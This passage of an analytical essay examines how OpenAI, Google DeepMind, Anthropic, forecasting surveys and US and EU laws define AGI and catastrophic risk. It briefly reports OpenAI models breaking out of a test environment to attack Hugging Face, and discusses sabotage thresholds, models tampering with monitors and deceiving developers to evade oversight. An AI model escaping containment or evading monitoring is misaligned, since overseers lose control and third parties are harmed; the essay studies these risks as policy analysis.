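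In 2026 the opposite happened. A month after Altman's principles, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI did bring back harmful manipulation that month, along with loss of control, but in a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements.

### What changed OpenAI's research in 2026

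In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Those are the three tracked categories. None of these leaders is assigned Altman's question of who holds power, though other parts of the company may work on it.

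The clearest change in the work of OpenAI's researchers came from that accident and from a threshold in the company's framework. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for each tracked ability, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and isolated risky experiments from the internet. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

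New monitoring systems used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what they monitored, one of the few figures OpenAI has given for the resources a safety measure requires. Altman promised to make significant use of the OpenAI Foundation's resources for resilience but did not name a sum, so it's hard to tell whether spending matched the promise.

Much of this work was on alignment and control, although hacking sounds like a problem of misuse. The reason is that a model able to break into well-defended systems could also break out of its developer's own. A threshold that seems to belong under one heading can therefore lead to research under another.

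On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the designation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before release.

Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, points out that OpenAI's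 own researchers were warning at the time that the most capable systems were becoming harder to monitor.

Astra thus received two labels in one week. The cybersecurity label obliged OpenAI to do something and the AGI label did not.

OpenAI may be looking for a better measure of general ability. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

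(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the score. Perplexity is far easier to calculate than a share of economically valuable work. But Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. They also don't propose a value for that limit or say who would check that laboratories keep to it.

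### Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving out structural risk

Google DeepMind is more explicit than OpenAI about how it chose its scope. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for systems at Level 4 of the Levels of AGI, on a par with the top one percent of skilled adults. They consider only severe harm, by which they mean incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They then sort the possible causes into four areas:

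- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** no change to a single person or system would have prevented the harm.

The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment.

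The choice of Level 4 and the expected date of powerful AI both affect which alignment problems Shah and colleagues study. They concentrate on abilities they can foresee, so they leave to later work both superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it reasons or learns during use. They also think it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers could quickly apply to current models.

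Shah and colleagues state that their four risk areas apply to AI in general, so their definition of AGI doesn't explain why they include alignment and exclude structural risks. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work on them, and because human mistakes rarely meet the very high bar for severe harm. They leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, "often with each risk requiring a bespoke approach", and because these risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address", since they often call for new norms or institutions.

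The strength of both reasons for leaving out structural risks doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. Dafoe, whose own definition of transformative AI centred on wealth and power, co-wrote the paper, which suggests that its scope came from the task of writing a technical plan for a developer. A governance scholar can contribute to such a plan and still hold a broader view of the dangers.

The argument that developers are badly placed to act is stronger for some structural risks than for others. A laboratory can't write a country's surveillance laws, but it can decide whether to cut its own safety testing because a competitor has, and hardly anyone is better placed to discuss standards with that competitor. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They call technical solutions only half of the picture and hope their paper will help build a consensus that prevents a race to the bottom. They also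 expect some alignment techniques to help governance, because a developer who can train a model towards almost any target could also train it to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

The definitions of the four areas shape the research more than Level 4 does. Misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended. Suppose a company builds a monitoring system for a government, and both intend its effects on the opposition. Neither the user nor the AI has gone against the developer's intent, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. It might not be structural either, because one executive could have refused the contract. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive, and this seems to be one of the gaps. Some researchers also count it as an alignment problem when many AI systems serve many people with conflicting aims, but this plan treats most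 of the resulting harms as structural and does not address them.

All this concerns one paper. It doesn't show that DeepMind's other researchers ignore how AI systems interact or what they do to society.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. The definition is based on capability, but the number of copies adds a measure of scale. Amodei still uses the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which discusses the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, losing control of a model, and authoritarian states building AI first. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies and setting speed limits on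 AI that improves itself.

Anthropic's working plan uses other terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and has four thresholds:

1. AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
2. AI that can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
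3. AI that people rely on heavily and that has enough access, independence and capacity for deceit to carry out serious sabotage.
4. AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the "global balance of power".

The weapons thresholds concern misuse, while the sabotage threshold concerns alignment. A system meets the sabotage threshold only if it has the ability and people have given it an important role. This is a sensible departure from pure capability definitions, since the same model is more dangerous when it helps to train its successor than when it is not in use.

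Anthropic's research threshold is motivated by concern about the balance of power. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons among the fields that matter, but for now it tests only for progress in AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Most of what it plans to do at the threshold is technical work on security and alignment: ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and better tests of its safeguards. Closer to the original concern, Anthropic also recommends that all developers be able to show that even insiders with full access, up to the chief executive, could not easily use a model to cause a catastrophe.

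Thinking about structural risk also led Anthropic to promise less. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This reasoning may be right, but it is also convenient for a company in a race. Anthropic kept some conditional promises, such as delaying development when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that its models are safe. It may also pause voluntarily, and in late November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic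 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### A threshold that depended on one word

Anthropic's research threshold is the best evidence from the three companies that wording can change safety work. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

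In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling research effort need not double the results.

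Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and clarified in April 2026 that the doubling referred to progress in AI, not researchers' output. In July it also excluded cases where AI tools speed up research but only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold (9^1.97) instead of 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards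 thinking it had not.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, and without the words "or expect", the same evidence would not have been enough. Including them is reasonable because progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. But outsiders can examine an observation more easily than a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to judge this one.

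An earlier version of the threshold led to research before anyone agreed that a model had crossed it. That version required Anthropic to make a case about the risks of misalignment once a model passed a certain level of ability at AI research. By early 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had passed that level. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 60 pages. Anthropic would surely have studied misalignment without the policy, but it might not have set out its arguments at such length for outsiders to review.

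The policy leaves less catastrophic concerns to Anthropic's rules for users and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic's research institute also produced the growth scenarios by Korinek and colleagues discussed earlier. Another department may handle a risk that a company's safety plan omits, so the last column of the table below describes only the documents.

| Document | What it defines | Risks in scope | Left out or deferred |
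|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | AGI, by economically valuable work | Unsafe AGI, harmful uses, concentrated power, races between developers | Nothing explicitly |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm, by deaths, injuries and economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement; five further abilities under study | Persuasion; risks that tests of a model can't measure |
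| Altman, principles (2026) | No definition of AGI | Concentrated power, new pathogens, cyberattacks, misalignment | Nothing explicitly |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind (2025) | Level 4 AGI and severe harm to humanity | Misuse, misalignment | Mistakes, structural risks, goal drift, superintelligence |
| Anthropic, scaling policy (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk and four thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Less catastrophic harms; automated research outside AI, for now |

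## How the wording of forecasting questions changes the expected date

Google DeepMind's safety plan favours methods that developers can apply quickly, partly because powerful AI may arrive by 2030. Such a plan relies on a forecast of when that will happen, and the forecast depends a good deal on how the question is worded. The clearest evidence comes from a series of surveys in which different groups of AI researchers answered differently worded questions about what looks like the same event.

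### Every task and every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated the date of full automation of labour, when engineers could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people.

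Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked both questions again in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. In both questions, they told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

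| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The early dates differ too. In 2023, respondents gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

If anything, the order should be reversed. A lorry driver's job consists of tasks such as steering, securing the load and filling in customs forms. Once machines did every task better and more cheaply, people would have no advantage in any occupation.

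Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though it would be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. They also point to differences beyond the definitions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a war might have given a later date for occupations. The occupations group also had to estimate when four particular jobs (lorry driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) would be automated, and think of one likely to be among the last. Some respondents may also have taken "occupations" to include more physical work, or "automation" to mean adoption, despite the instructions.

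The 2016 results give some support to the explanation about particular jobs. Researchers expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years, but put the automation of AI research, which is one of those tasks, 80 to 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied. Researchers seem to give later dates when they picture a real job, perhaps especially their own. In 2023, the jobs they most often named as likely to be automated last were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced very quickly.

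The expected date changed even between two equivalent ways of asking about the same probability curve. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which AI would have a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. On the question about tasks, the first method put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

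Combining the task and occupation answers is harder to justify. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* notes that treating them as answers to the same question gives a median of 2073, 26 years later than one group's answer and 43 years earlier than the other's.

None of these dates is very reliable to within a decade. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof by Alpöge and Claude described earlier came in November 2026, only three years after the survey. The forecast was already odd in 2023, because it fell three years after the date predicted for machines outdoing people at every task.

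### A model car and an Atari game

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has tried to reduce this ambiguity with detailed criteria. Its two main questions about general AI both require a single system to pass several tests.

The weaker question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Among other things, the system must pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

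The stronger question has four requirements, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a play-money betting site, sets out in full:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to unmask it.
- Given suitable robot hands and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
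- It averages at least 90 percent on a set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each.
- It solves at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

A demonstration of all four would settle the question, as would a credible statement from the developers that their system could do all four, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

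Metaculus has a third question, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), which has attracted far fewer forecasters.

| Metaculus question | Date of estimate | Even chance by | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About mid-2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | About mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Transformative AI | Mid-2025 | June 2037 | August 2029 to May 2059 |

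The first two rows come from a Metaculus listing. By February 2026, the date for transformative AI had moved back to May 2040, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. So someone can quote "Metaculus" accurately and still choose between dates almost 13 years apart.

The detailed criteria are precise but don't always measure what people care about. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* argued that robotics was probably the hardest requirement of the stronger question. A system that could do all office work would fail if it couldn't build the car, and one that built the car and passed the exams might still be useless as an office worker. In the Turing test, a judge could identify an otherwise convincing model by asking for something its developer had trained it to refuse. Better safety training could therefore delay "general AI" without making the model less capable.

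*Forecasting AGI* compared this with a Manifold question that required only the ability to do any intellectual task a person can. Manifold traders gave AGI a 47 percent chance of arriving before 2028, when Metaculus forecasters gave it an even chance of arriving by mid-2030. The Manifold traders also gave AGI a 14 percent chance of arriving during 2025, while traders on two other betting sites gave OpenAI a 24 or 27 percent chance of *announcing* AGI that year. Different people were betting on each site, but it is reasonable to think an announcement more likely than AGI itself.

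These estimates also change over time, not only with wording. The expected date for the stronger question moved from mid-2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October. It was September 2032 in March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved its copy of the *Metaculus AGI Question*, and November 2030 a few months later. That swing is about as large as the present difference between the weaker and stronger questions. The criteria had also changed slightly by March 2026. The saved copy requires an average of 90 percent on the exams but no longer sets a minimum for each subject.

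### What the expert panel forecast in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, superforecasters, and members of the public. In the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel two very different questions about advanced AI. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

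One question concerned AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

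A reader could easily take this to mean an even chance of AGI by 2050, but 2050 is the answer only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. To reach 50 percent overall, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the 50 percent given for 2050 and the 75 percent given for 2065, so the date is around 2057. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate, since they may come from different people.)

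The cost condition makes sense for a question about the labour market, because a firm has little reason to replace a bookkeeper who costs $40 an hour with a machine that costs $400. But the condition could mislead someone who studies misuse. A terrorist group that wants one new virus might pay ten times a virologist's wages for an AI system that could do the work, so the system could be dangerous for years before it was cheap enough to count as AGI. A footnote in the institute's summary words the definition differently. It compares AI with top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard of skill, and does not mention cost.

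Asking what a panel will agree on adds another complication, since people can agree too early or too late. In its earlier persuasion tournament, the institute asked when Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 21 percent chance by 2050, according to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios. Yet in the follow-up survey described above, superforecasters gave AGI itself only a 13 percent chance by 2070, twenty years later.

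The other question in the eighth wave used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are at Level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at Level 8 (the century), agriculture is at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans is at Level 10 (the epoch). On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, a 24 percent chance of being at Level 9 and an 11 percent chance of being at Level 10.

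Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI corresponds roughly to Levels 9 and 10, which together got 35 percent. Yet the panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). So the panel thought AI more likely to rival agriculture in impact by 2040 than to qualify as AGI by then, while Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about a decade before transformative AI.

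Part of the difference is statistical, since the 35 percent is an average and the 20 percent comes from medians. The panel may also agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform the world without being good at everything. Or people may apply a grand label more freely when nothing measurable depends on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the tenth wave expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. That is more than double the recent rate, but modest for a change on the scale of agriculture.

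The panel has had trouble with wording before. The first wave of its survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one. An answer of 30 percent for rapid progress predicts the share of panelists who will choose it, but can be misread as a 30 percent chance of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that exactly 30 percent would choose it would also be certain that most would not. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised how the institute had framed and reported the question, and the institute revised its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

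### Whether a ten-year programme would finish in time

The expected date matters to a funder because safety research is most useful if it is ready before the system it concerns. Suppose a funder is considering a programme on the theory of how trained systems acquire goals, running from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, and the results will be useless if the AI arrives first.

Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that forecasters gave for arrival by the end of year *t*. Since the AI hasn't arrived yet, the chance that it overtakes the programme is

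(*F*(2036) − *F*(2026)) / (1 − *F*(2026)).

The 2023 survey of researchers gives a 10 percent date and a 50 percent date for each wording. We can draw a rough curve for each by starting at zero at the end of 2023 and joining the points with straight lines. For machines that beat people at every task, *F* is then 7.5 percent in 2026 and 28 percent in 2036, so the chance of being overtaken is 20.5 / 92.5, or about 22 percent. For full automation of labour, *F* rises from 2.1 to 9.3 percent, and the chance is about 7 percent.

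The wording about tasks therefore triples the risk that the ten-year programme finishes too late, but this may not change the decision. The programme would have a 78 percent chance of finishing in time under that wording and a 93 percent chance under the other. A three-year project would have chances of 93 and 98 percent. The ten-year programme would be the better choice if its results were worth at least about 20 percent more than the shorter project's under the first wording, or about 5 percent more under the second. Hardly any funder can estimate the value of research precisely enough to distinguish between those two thresholds.

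| Forecast | Chance of overtaking a ten-year programme | Chance of overtaking a three-year project | How much more the longer one must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occupation, 2023 survey | 7% | 2% | 1.05 times |
| AGI, expert panel | 15% | 5% | 1.1 times |
| Every task, 2023 survey | 22% | 7% | 1.2 times |
| General AI, Metaculus | 75% | 42% | 2.3 times |

(The panel's row starts from zero in 2026 and rises in a straight line to 20 percent in 2039. The Metaculus row uses straight lines between the dates in its forecast.)

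Only the comparison between tasks and occupations comes close to isolating the effect of wording, because the other rows also differ in who answered and when. The 69-year gap between the medians, 2047 and 2116, matters less to this funder than the choice between a survey of researchers and a forecasting website, because most of the gap lies in the distant future. For a ten-year programme, the chance of very early arrival matters far more than which median is used.

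Late results aren necessarily worthless, since half a theory may be useful and AI might help finish the rest. A bigger problem with using a single deadline is that the deadline depends on the danger. Hospitals needed defences against AI-assisted hacking before September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, regardless of when people expected AGI. A project on unemployment might have until employers start replacing people in large numbers, which could be well after machines can do the work. A funder who uses one date for every project will start some too late and abandon others unnecessarily.

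### How researchers and funders use the dates

People who choose projects cite such dates. In a later essay, Karnofsky focused on AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wrote that the sooner such AI might arrive, the more important it seems to think now about making the change go well. Open Philanthropy likewise said that an estimate for transformative AI helped it choose between causes.

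Convergence Analysis gives the clearest example of how wording can affect a decision about research priorities. It says that when transformative AI arrives is critical to which threats people will face and which strategies make sense. After reviewing many forecasts, it found enough evidence to justify serious research into scenarios where transformative AI arrives soon, loosely defined as within about 15 years.

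In reaching that conclusion, the group gave little weight to the later of the two dates in the researcher survey. It wanted to know when transformative AI would first exist in a laboratory, and it suspected that the phrase "full automation of labour" had made people think about adoption. That is a sensible reading, but someone who defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy might just as sensibly have preferred the later date, and would have had a weaker case for hurrying. The group had started from its definition, which determined which forecast it relied on and so affected the case for the research.

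The wording's effect on the outcome is harder to determine. Convergence Analysis relied on many other forecasts, including those of Karnofsky and Cotra, and the survey's 10 percent chance by 2027 would have been reason enough for urgency. None of this shows that any grant would have gone elsewhere if a question had used "occupations" instead of "tasks". A funder who already wants to support quick, practical work can also find a forecast to justify it.

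Some evidence suggests that a later expected date does little to change priorities. In the persuasion tournament, AI experts gave a 46 percent chance that Bostrom would believe by 2050 that AGI exists, more than twice the superforecasters' figure. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide the time of 100 new researchers among several topics, both groups gave AI the largest share. The choice was hypothetical, with no money at stake. The question also covered only how much work to do on AI, and a date may have more influence on which kind of work to do first.

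### Fine print or general idea

All of this assumes that forecasters answer the question as written, and some clearly do. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The date for the weaker Metaculus question also suggests that people read the criteria. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics up to calculus in 2025, so the SAT was no longer much of an obstacle. Forecasters in mid-2026 still expected to wait more than a year, presumably for the Atari game, the Turing test or a single system that could do all the tasks.

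Other forecasters seem to have reacted more to the general idea than to the exact wording. In early 2026, one group on Metaculus expected world output to first exceed its previous peak by 25 percent about four years after AGI, or around 2036 given the forecast at the time of general AI in 2032. Another group expected output to first exceed its previous peak by at least 30 percent in 2059. It's difficult to see why another five percentage points should take more than two decades. A third group, in the listing from about mid-2026, expected growth of only 7.4 percent five years after AGI.

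The groups were small (66, 114 and 35 forecasters) and may not all have understood "AGI" the same way. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Still, a likely explanation is that people imagine an explosion when a question mentions "AGI" and think of economic history when it mentions only GDP. A similar effect may explain why researchers gave an earlier date for "tasks" than for "occupations".

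A forecasting site could test whether the term "general AI" changes the expected date by showing half of its users only the criteria for the stronger question, under a title such as "When will one computer system pass these four tests?" If their date differed by several years from the date given by users who saw the term, a funder would know that the published date depended partly on what forecasters took "general AI" to mean.

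## How laws decide which AI systems and harms count

Legislators have mostly avoided the terms that forecasters argue over, such as "transformative AI" and "AGI". The European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois instead use a test of the system or the company to determine who has duties, and a test of harm to determine which dangers those companies must work on.

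California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), became law in September 2025. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. The bill originally covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it after legislators agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these changes brought it into line with California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial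 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now match California's almost word for word.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Presumed to qualify above 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Other ways for a model to qualify | The European Commission can designate it | None | None | None |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
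| Harm | Serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |

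(The EU's reporting deadlines and outside checks come from a voluntary code, described below.)

In the three states, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier model". Most of the duties apply only to frontier model developers with over $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers still have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

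The three states define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
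3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause about weapons is mainly about misuse, and the one about evading control is about alignment. The clause about cyberattacks could cover either, but the words about human oversight narrow it. Suppose a gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a payment network, directs each step of the attack and does $2 billion of damage. The attack seems to fall outside the definition because people supervised the model throughout. It would probably count if the gang had given one instruction and left the model to run unsupervised.

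The list also omits ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice. If a model's bad advice about doses killed two patients in each of 40 hospitals, the 80 deaths would probably not count as a single incident either.

Structural harms are even less likely to qualify. Losing a job is not a serious injury or, on most readings, a loss of property, and mass job losses rarely result from a single incident. Gradual disempowerment may involve no incident at all. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three laws also exclude lawful federal government activity. If a federal agency ran the surveillance state described earlier, the laws would probably not cover it even if people died, because a government that can't lose power can make its surveillance lawful.

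All three states specify that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as lost property. If a model escaped its developer's control and set off a stock market crash, investors' losses would not count towards the billion dollars.

Legislators have reasons to leave job losses out of a law about dangerous models. Testing a single model would not show how many employers will replace their staff, and legislators can deal with unemployment through taxes and benefits. Leaving out cyberattacks that a model carries out under human supervision is harder to justify, because a developer can test whether the model has the skills to carry them out.

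### From a harm test to a research task

In California and New York, a large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. (Illinois requires one from 2028.) The plan must describe how the company decides that a model has a dangerous ability, tests for it, reduces the risk and uses outside evaluators. New York requires the plan to describe these "in detail".

A company needs people who build tests to carry out such a plan. For weapons, they might ask a model to fix a failed laboratory procedure and have a virologist grade the answer. For autonomous hacking, they might put the model in a mock company network and see how far it gets. For loss of control, they might check whether it tampers with the software that monitors it. The plan must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. That requirement probably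 helps alignment research most, because it applies before any customer sees the model.

However, the states leave the standards to the companies. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether a company is complying.

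Reporting "critical safety incidents" requires a different kind of work. These incidents include deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company can report such deception only if it can detect it, which gives companies a reason to study monitoring but also gives those that would rather not know a reason to look less carefully.

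Illinois tries to close the gap in enforcement with a yearly audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must employ or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted documents. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit only checks compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak plan.

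### What the EU's Code kept and what it narrowed

The EU's definition of harm is much broader. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from their effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Mass unemployment and concentrated power could qualify as effects on society.

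The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it or show another way that they comply.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks using the Act's broad categories. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and from concentration of power.

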